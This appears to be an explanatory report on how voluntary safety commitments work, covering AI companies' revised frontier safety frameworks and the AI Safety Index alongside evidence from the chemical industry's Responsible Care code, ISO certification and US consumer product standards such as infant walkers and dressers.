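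Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old pledge was never as firm as many people thought. A footnote let the company loosen its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. This exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version broadened it. The company used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

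The two researchers, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

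They also have several criticisms. Anthropic let people believe that the pledge was binding, and some have lost trust in its other commitments as a result. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment will attract much less attention than a pause would have. Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress, since independent review of the new reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. And if collective action is the real problem, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation.

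Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was also incomplete. It ran to about 14,000 words, yet Zhu found that Anthropic had not acknowledged 58 of the 86 material changes on a strict reading, or 27 on a lenient one. The company explained the end of the pause pledge at length but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and the framework's changelog discloses this. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

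Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Zhu classifies as mainly a weakening. But Meta still requires strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower before it releases the model, and the Seoul text allowed deployment on roughly those terms. Some of the weakenings Zhu counts are therefore compatible with what the companies promised in 2024. A clause that depends on competitors is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text, which had no such exception.

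### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, treats all four changes as a retreat. Its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

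The index covers nine companies and looks beyond their frameworks, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against an absolute standard. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

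| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The five companies that have a safety framework received the top five grades for frameworks, but xAI, one of the five, scored only slightly higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. Reviewers gave the two Chinese companies a little credit for having safety teams and criticised xAI for not naming anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

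A panel of people less worried about AI might well have graded every company higher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. In the institute's summary, Russell says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed.

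The panel's views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic's framework first, but this only weakly confirms the index's ranking, because the index took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The evidence for the retreat from pause pledges is stronger, since anyone can compare the old and new wording.

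Mistral publishes its model weights, so the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The complaint has some merit for particular indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights.

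That argument is much weaker for the indicators on frameworks. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which apply to both open and closed models, and a company that publishes its weights can also publish a policy. If anything, the thresholds matter more for an open model, because a company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies.

### Competition or better knowledge

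Companies may have loosened their frameworks because competition made the old promises too hard to keep, or because they had learned that the old rules were badly designed. The evidence supports the first explanation for some parts of the frameworks and the second for others.

Better knowledge is a good explanation for many changes to tests and thresholds. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were little more than chatbots, so it is unsurprising that the details changed over three years of rapid progress. The company kept the safeguards it had already built. It also says the policy led it to develop filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which it deployed in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is some of the best evidence that a framework changed anyone's conduct. The many new commitments in recent versions are also consistent with companies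 still working out what a framework should contain.

That explanation fits the pause pledges poorly. Nobody at Anthropic reported finding that powerful models were safer than the company had assumed in 2023, and it had become less able to show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Its main argument against pausing alone is that rivals might carry on and set the pace, which it thinks likely enough to prepare for. That prediction could be right, but it is about competition. The new clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also refer to competitors, as the Prisoners' Dilemma would lead one to expect.

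Writing their own rules also gives these companies an option that a shipowner in a speed zone lacks. If conforming becomes too burdensome, a company can change the rule instead of breaking it. It may then appear to conform very well to the latest version while the framework has less effect, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can follow the revisions. Anthropic was criticized for rewriting its framework, but the company evidently preferred that to promising to stop alone.

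In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

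## The chemical industry's code and certified management standards

Nobody has measured the effects of AI companies' promises well, but the chemical industry provides better evidence of what a voluntary code can do. Some US chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety code in 1989. The government was already collecting yearly reports of toxic emissions from chemical plants, so researchers could compare companies that had joined with companies that had not.

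The code was a response to the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people living near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one hurt them all. The companies therefore faced another Prisoners' Dilemma over safety.

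The industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date it to the mid-1980s and count versions in 45 countries by 2000. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted it in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. A decade later, the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

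### A code without outside checks

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as emergency planning, pollution, process safety and workers' health. These practices specified what a company should organise rather than the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could meet this by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

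Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may punish one another. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, for instance when a lagging company's performance came up in a closed meeting of chief executives.

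The US nuclear power industry had a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, backed by a much stronger threat. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose history of the institute King and Lenox cite, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

### The problem of who joins

Companies that join a voluntary programme usually differ from those that stay out. In 1990, Responsible Care members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms in the industry. They also polluted more than was typical for their size and products. Well-known companies have the most to lose from an industry's bad reputation. Heavy polluters may want the protection of membership, since after an accident a member can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

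A simple comparison of members with non-members therefore confuses the effect of the programme with the kind of company that joins it. Suppose that emissions changed as follows:

| Group | Before the programme | After the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −20% |
| Non-joiners | 50 tonnes | 35 tonnes | −30% |

Joiners now emit more than twice as much as non-joiners, but they already emitted twice as much before the programme existed. They cut their emissions by a fifth, while non-joiners made a larger cut without the programme. Comparing these two changes, a method called difference-in-differences, is fairer than looking at either group's current emissions or the joiners' cut alone. By this method, joiners did 10 percentage points worse than they would have done outside the programme.

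That conclusion assumes the joiners would otherwise have cut their emissions by 30% too. Perhaps they joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, and would have cut it by only 15% without the programme. In that case, the programme would have increased their reduction by 5 percentage points.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit. Each firm's score was the average amount by which its plants exceeded or fell short of that level. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores, by 0.045 a year. The gap was small compared with the standard deviation between firms, which was 0.8, but it was statistically significant.

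The result was no longer significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between members and non-members. But this test relied only on firms that joined or left during those years, and there were few of them. Membership among the firms in the study rose from 130 to 160.

King and Lenox's before-and-after comparison is more informative. Before 1990, association members and other firms cut their total emissions at similar rates, after adjustment for size and other characteristics. From 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members and by 1.7 among members, a difference of 9.1 points. The difference was slightly larger when they compared each firm with itself over time.

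The comparison with non-members could still mislead in two ways. As King and Lenox suggest, the programme may have turned public attention toward companies outside it, which would make non-members a poor guide to what members would have done without it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, and so looked dirtier than they were. The study does rule out crediting the code with the general trend. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have shown large cuts whatever the code contributed.

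In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied on instrumental variables, factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Their earlier working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure does not directly change emissions at Dow's Louisiana plant. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, the programme is a likely cause.

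By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of decline.

The size of that increase is doubtful. In the working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, the estimated effect lay between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Members' plants polluted about 20% more per employee before the correction for selection, but only 3% to 5% more after it, a gap that was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent harm in that version therefore came from which companies joined. The method also assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, though Dow might well do so.

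There is good evidence that the code did not reduce members' pollution by much, and weaker evidence that the code increased it. Membership could have increased pollution by relieving companies of public pressure that would otherwise have made them clean up. The working paper's results partly fit this explanation, since the code seemed to have its worst effects at plants that were already fairly clean, while some of the dirtiest improved.

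### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100, which would be a reduction of roughly 15% from the same starting point.

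The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. For accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code, the first method gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, which is larger than its figure for all accidents. That is hard to believe if both figures cover the same plants. Still, both methods gave a reduction, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

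A code without inspectors may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because accidents do more harm to the company itself. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. Preventing accidents therefore has a larger private benefit (b in the earlier inequality), so advice on preventing them can change a company's behaviour even if nobody checks. It has less reason to act on advice about emissions.

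### When outside audits became compulsory

The association added a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations or measure plants' emissions. In 2002 the association announced a larger reform. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by then government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988. Members had less to gain from a code that mostly repeated the law, and some had begun to distance themselves from it.

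Academic criticism may also have helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report which found that his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to their findings that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

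Third-party certification of the management system began in 2005. Every member had until the end of 2007 to pass audits by an accredited outside firm, and had to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors visited both headquarters and plants. Outside certification met one of the main objections to the old programme, and the US defence department has since turned to outside assessment of its suppliers' cybersecurity. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but they did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

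Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change elsewhere, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. In the 2013 draft of the study, emissions fell at both groups of plants, but the rate of decline at members' plants did not change relative to the others once certification began. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

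Because the association required all its members to be certified, these studies avoid a common selection problem, in which only the best performers apply. Companies could still avoid certification by leaving the association, but both studies corrected for the choice to belong. Their results cover only what certification added to a code that members had followed, at least on paper, for 15 years. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, especially on serious accidents, which are rare. Even so, regular outside audits did not produce the large improvement that critics of self-attestation might have expected. A company can pass an audit of its management system without becoming much cleaner if it sets itself an easy target and manages it competently.

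### ISO 14001 and compliance with the law

The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. A certified facility must set up a system for managing its environmental effects and let outside auditors examine that system. Certification does not require the facility to meet a pollution target, or even to show that it obeys environmental law better than before.

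Certified facilities nonetheless seem to obey the law more. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation*, studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 held certificates by the end of 2001. They compared certified and uncertified facilities, adjusting for how likely each was to seek a certificate given its size, past violations, emissions and other characteristics. Certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

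The raw gap was much smaller, at about four days a year. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%. The other 21 days come from the statistical adjustments, which imply that without certification, the certified facilities would have had worse records than the rest. This is plausible, because facilities with middling records were more likely to seek certificates than those that had always or never complied. But the result depends heavily on whether the adjustments were right.

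Potoski and Prakash think that many violations come from ignorance or poor management, which a better system can correct. An auditor who insists on a list of the facility's legal duties may help a manager find a problem before an inspector does. In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. But Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft cites a study by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

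Part of the disagreement may arise because certified companies differ greatly in how seriously they take the standard. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply, depending partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. A count of certificates would have missed these differences because all the firms were certified.

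Facilities that implement ISO 14001 thoroughly also perform better environmentally than uncertified ones. Those that implement it poorly perform about the same as uncertified ones, and the average certified facility shows no clear advantage. A company can thus adopt the standard and satisfy an auditor while doing little of what it requires in daily work.

### Safer firms and safer certificates

The clearest evidence in favour of certification comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing occupational health and safety, and the basis for the current ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked records from some of the world's largest certifiers for 1995 to 2016 to US government data on injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces.

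They found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Certification then reduced cases by a further 20%, and cases serious enough to require a job change or restricted duties fell by 24%. To estimate these reductions, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed.

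Suppose ordinary workplaces have ten cases a year, and those about to seek certificates have nine. If certification then reduces cases by 20%, the certified workplaces will have 7.2. Of the 2.8-case gap between certified and ordinary workplaces, 1.0 existed before certification because safer firms were the ones seeking it, and certification produced the other 1.8.

A buyer who wants a safe supplier can rely on the whole gap of 2.8, because the buyer doesn't need to know why the supplier is safe. A government considering mandatory certification should expect an effect of at most 1.8, and perhaps less, because firms that choose certification may be the ones most willing to act on it. Some may also have hired a better safety manager at the same time, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to the certificate.

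This may help explain why certification appeared to work here but not in Responsible Care, where every member had to get it. Chemical companies had also used similar management practices for years, so an audit had less to improve. Employers bear part of the cost of injuries to their own workers, but chemical companies also bear part of the cost of accidents, and the audits had no detectable effect on accidents.

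### ISO/IEC 42001 for AI

AI companies can now obtain a certificate of the same type. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification firms, not ISO, do the audits. A companion standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for these firms' competence and impartiality (summarised by iTeh Standards, 2025), and national accreditation bodies check the firms. One of them, BSI, is accredited by American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

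The think tank CEPA lists six large holders of the certificate, including three of the leading frontier developers. Their certificates differ in what they cover:

| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models on Azure, and Security Copilot |
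| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |
| Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services | Parts of their AI operations |

Most of these descriptions come from the companies. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and named Schellman as the certifier. Microsoft names the products its certificate covers, and Gauthier and Leist do the same for IBM in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* takes its description of OpenAI's certificate from OpenAI's security page. A customer has to read a certificate's scope closely, because a certificate for a company's cloud products may not cover the team that trains its next model.

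The certificate requires a third-party assessment, which most of the frontier companies' other safety promises lack. But the auditor checks how a company manages risk, not whether its models are safe. As CEPA notes, a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A certified company also remains free to decide how much risk to accept. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, and CEPA still counted it among the certificate holders some months later.

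Neither CEPA nor the companies' announcements report any measured effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on safety. Such an effect would be hard to isolate because developers that seek certification may already do better than others. Anthropic, for example, had the second-highest score in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, and that study used documents from before the company announced its certificate. A comparison of certified and uncertified developers would probably favour the certified ones even if the audits had changed nothing.

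The demand for certificates comes largely from business customers, who want evidence that somebody has examined their supplier. If Christmann and Taylor's findings carry over to AI, how thoroughly companies implement the standard will depend on whether those customers check more than the certificate.

To measure the effect, researchers would need comparable incident records from certified and uncertified AI developers, from before and after certification. King and Lenox could do their study because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

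## Product safety standards and liability in the United States

US makers of consumer products have stronger reasons to follow voluntary standards than chemical companies, which risked little more than embarrassment if they neglected their industry's code. If a product injures someone, the victim can sue, and a jury may treat a breach of the standard as evidence against the manufacturer. If too many manufacturers ignore a standard, the federal regulator can replace it with a mandatory one.

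### How courts use a voluntary standard

Many of these lawsuits allege negligence, meaning that the defendant caused harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable partly by looking at custom, the normal practice of others in the same position. Custom includes standards from private organisations and recommendations from government agencies.

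Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion in the leading case, *The T. J. Hooper*, describes two tugs that towed coal barges up the US east coast in March 1928. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, met a gale the next day and each lost a barge off New Jersey. Neither tug carried a radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings in time for them to take shelter.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) notes that some tugs had radios at the time and others did not. The owner could therefore argue that going without one was normal in the trade. Hand still found the tugs at fault. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

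The usual summary of the modern rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), which is not itself law but which courts often follow. Section 13 covers custom, including voluntary standards, while sections 14 and 16 cover statutes:

| | Defendant broke it | Defendant followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard (section 13) | Evidence of negligence | Evidence of care |
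| Safety statute (sections 14 and 16) | Negligent, unless there is an excuse | Evidence of care |

According to Pope's *Standard of care slides*, a victim can cite a company's departure from industry custom as evidence of negligence, and a company can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Neither kind of evidence settles the case. The rule for statutes applies only if the legislature meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and protect the type of person who was harmed. Even then, a company that obeys the statute can be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more.

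Following a standard is some evidence that a firm took reasonable care, because other firms' practice suggests which precautions are affordable. But ordinary behaviour may be careless, and compliance confirms only that a firm "has behaved in an ordinary way", in the words of a Restatement comment quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. Under a New Mexico jury instruction on NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is likewise evidence of ordinary care but not conclusive.

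Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions on technology and found that judges apply these rules much as written. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and breaching one rarely did by itself. Much of the argument was about whether a standard applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The sample was fairly small and left out unreported cases, so it is weak evidence of how standards affect settlements.

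Medicine is the main exception, since doctors' normal practice largely defines the care they owe. Hurwitz and Lu link this deference with licensing and professional discipline, which most people who build AI systems do not face.

Following a voluntary standard can save a manufacturer money even if it is not conclusive evidence in a negligence case. For example, suppose a manufacturer expects one lawsuit every ten years, with $10 million at stake. Juries would find it negligent 70% of the time if it had ignored the standard and 40% of the time if it had followed it. Following the standard then saves an average of $3 million per lawsuit, or $300,000 a year. If compliance costs less than that, the standard is in effect binding on the firm. The remaining 40% risk also gives the firm a reason to take sensible precautions that the standard leaves out.

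### When the regulator must rely on a voluntary standard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal regulator of most household products. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and firms are likely to substantially comply with it.

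How many injuries a standard prevents depends on both how well it works and how many products meet it. If a standard prevents 90% of injuries from the products that meet it, but only half the products on sale do, it prevents 45% of injuries overall. A weaker standard that prevents 45% of injuries with perfect compliance has the same effect. The Act does not define "adequately" or "substantial compliance" with a number, so firms and the commission can argue about either.

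An industry can therefore avoid mandatory rules by writing a good standard and following it. This gives firms a shared interest in conforming. But a small manufacturer's own conduct has little effect on whether compliance is substantial, so it may do best by ignoring the standard while its competitors comply. This is the same Prisoners' Dilemma as before. The Act does, however, give the commission a reason to buy and test products.

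### Infant walkers

An infant walker is a wheeled seat that lets a baby move around before it can walk. Babies in walkers sometimes fall down stairs, a hazard that the federal rules for walkers, dating from 1971, did not cover. ASTM International, a private standards body, first published a voluntary standard for walkers in 1986. Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission began working with ASTM on stair falls in 1994, and in 1997 ASTM added a requirement that a walker either be too wide for a standard doorway or stop when a wheel drops over a step.

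Injuries fell steeply, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018) and several of the regulator's own publications, including CPSC's *Nursery Products Report* (2000) and a web page, CPSC (2008). The estimates cover children under 15 months whom US emergency departments treated:

| Year | Injuries | Rules on stair falls |
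|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,650 | None |
| 1992 | 25,700 | None |
| 1995 | 20,100 | None |
| 1997 | 14,300 | Voluntary requirement added |
| 1999 | 8,800 | Voluntary |
| 2003 | 3,201 | Voluntary |
| 2005 | 2,600 | Voluntary |
| 2014 | 2,001 | Mandatory since 2010 |

The voluntary standard cannot explain all of the fall between 1992 and 2005. About half of it had happened by 1997, when few families could have owned a walker that met the new requirement. Walker sales also fell, from just under 2 million a year in the early 1990s to about 600,000 in 2005, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2010), and the number of walkers in use fell by 55% between 1996 and 2005. Many parents had switched to stationary activity centres, which have no wheels.

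If injuries had fallen only as much as walker use did, they would have dropped from 20,100 in 1995 to about 9,000 in 2005. The actual number was 71% lower than that, so the walkers still in use had apparently become much safer. Most of the overall decline was in injuries from falls down stairs, the hazard that the 1997 requirement addressed. This is good evidence that the standard worked, although parents may also have become more careful around stairs.

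Compliance was harder to establish. In the early 2000s, Huffman wrote in *Tips from Other Journals* that nobody knew how far the industry complied, and that many manufacturers did not belong to organisations that required compliance. By 2010, all four domestic manufacturers had trade association certificates based on independent laboratory tests. The commission's staff tested a few products and concluded that two foreign manufacturers and a domestic importer were probably not complying. All seven firms belonged to the trade association, so membership was again an unreliable sign of compliance.

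By then, Congress had overridden the reliance rule for durable baby products with a 2008 law that required the commission to issue mandatory standards at least as strict as the voluntary ones. For walkers, the commission mostly copied ASTM's text but made the tests more exact. In the stair test, a falling weight pulls a walker with a dummy in it toward the edge of a table. ASTM's calculations assumed an eight-pound walker, but the five that the staff weighed were between 11 and 14 pounds, so the new rule required testers to use each walker's actual weight. It also specified the pulleys, rope and table, because laboratories using different equipment could get different results for the same walker.

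In the four years after the mandatory rule, average annual injuries from infant walkers were 22.7% lower than in the four years before, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. That is about 700 fewer injuries a year, from a baseline of roughly 3,000. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the rule may have contributed to the decline, along with lower use of walkers and the disappearance of old ones from homes.

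Two facts suggest that the rule helped reduce injuries. Injuries showed no significant trend from 2004 to 2008, so the later fall did not just continue a steady decline. The rule also made it easier for officials to stop substandard walkers at the border, and all ten models that sellers recalled between 2001 and 2010 were imports. However, The Hospitalist reports that the overall decline from 2003 to 2014 was not statistically significant.

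Laundry detergent packets, which small children mistake for sweets, provide a clearer test of a voluntary standard. ASTM published one for them at the end of 2015. In *Evaluation of the impact of the voluntary safety standard*, Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, used reports to US poison centres from July 2012 to December 2017 to estimate how the rate of child exposures changed. After adjusting for sales, seasons and existing trends, the study found that the standard was associated with 28.6% fewer exposures and 36.8% fewer that needed medical treatment. Rodgers thinks the true effect may be larger because some firms improved their packaging early. The study had no comparison group, so another change at the same time could explain some of the fall. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence that a voluntary safety standard can reduce injuries.

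### Dressers and the STURDY Act

The voluntary standard for dressers seems to have failed both conditions of the reliance rule. A dresser can fall on a child who pulls out the drawers and climbs them. ASTM's standard required a dresser to stay upright with all its drawers open and empty, and with a 50-pound weight on a single open drawer. It also required a strap to attach the dresser to a wall.

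*Furniture and television tip-over injuries to children* (Lu, Badeti and colleagues, 2021) reports that in tests the commission published in 2016, 51% of 61 dressers and similar units failed the stability requirements and 30% came without a strap. In a smaller test by the campaign group Kids in Danger, only 47% of 19 units passed. Manufacturers that skipped the tests were unlikely to lose customers, because shoppers can't judge stability by looking. That can only partly explain the noncompliance, since warning labels are easy to see and only 8% of the 61 units had fully compliant ones.

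Critics also thought the standard was too weak. The 50-pound test weight is lighter than many five-year-olds, and the tests used hard floors and did not cover dressers with several full drawers open at once. Members of the ASTM committee rejected a proposal to raise the weight to 60 pounds, and a trade association for more than 200 furniture companies also opposed the increase. Manufacturers worried about cost, although at least one dresser that could pass the tougher test sold for under $100.

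Fear of lawsuits had apparently not been enough to make manufacturers comply. In 2016 Ikea recalled millions of dressers and agreed to pay $50 million to settle claims over deaths. The commission published its tests that same year, so they can't show whether other manufacturers became more careful afterwards.

The rate of dresser injuries among children fell from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2010 to 3.5 in 2019, before any mandatory stability rule. This was partly because families were replacing heavy cathode-ray televisions with flat screens, which are lighter and less likely to tip forward. The rate of accidents in which a television and a dresser fell together dropped from 1.8 to 0.3 per 100,000, which accounts for almost half of the decline in dresser injuries. A public campaign to anchor furniture began in 2015 and may explain some of the rest. About half of the tested dressers failed, so it would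 be hard to credit much of the decline to the voluntary standard.

The commission began work on a mandatory rule in 2017 and issued it in CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), after finding an unreasonable risk of injury and death. That rule never took effect. After the commission issued it, Congress passed the STURDY Act (Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth), and ASTM produced a revised standard. The commission judged the ASTM standard good enough in April 2023 and made it mandatory from that September, according to CPSC (2023).

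The industry's standards body thus kept a large part in writing the rule, but manufacturers could no longer choose to ignore it. Campaigners did not get everything they wanted either, since an earlier version of the bill covered dressers of every height, but CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* applies the mandatory standard only to those at least 27 inches tall.

Some sellers still break the rule. In March 2026 the regulator warned people to stop using a dresser that violated it and repeated its estimate that furniture tip-overs cause about ten deaths and 5,300 injuries a year (CPSC, 2026). Two recalls that summer covered nearly 27,000 units for sale on Walmart's and Amazon's websites (Home News Now, *CPSC announces 2 recalls involving nearly 27,000 clothing storage units*, 2026). Nobody had reported an injury from either product, but under a mandatory standard the regulator can act on a violation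 without first showing that the design is dangerous.

### Statutory defences

Some states have tried to encourage conformity through statutory defences. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business sued for negligence over a data breach can defeat the claim by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those of ISO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The Act does not require businesses to adopt any security standard.

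In the earlier example, a complete defence would cut a conforming firm's chance of losing from 40% to zero. Conforming would then save the firm $700,000 a year instead of $300,000, so more firms should adopt the standard, but they would lose the incentive to do more than it requires. The value of the defence therefore depends on the quality of the standard. A court could also no longer find, as Hand did, that everyone in the trade had been careless.

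There seems to be no good evidence on whether these laws raise adoption. Researchers could compare firms in Ohio with similar firms in neighbouring states before and after 2018, but firms rarely publish the necessary records of their security programmes. The effect may be modest, because Ohio's defence does not cover claims for breach of contract, and many firms operate in states without such a law.

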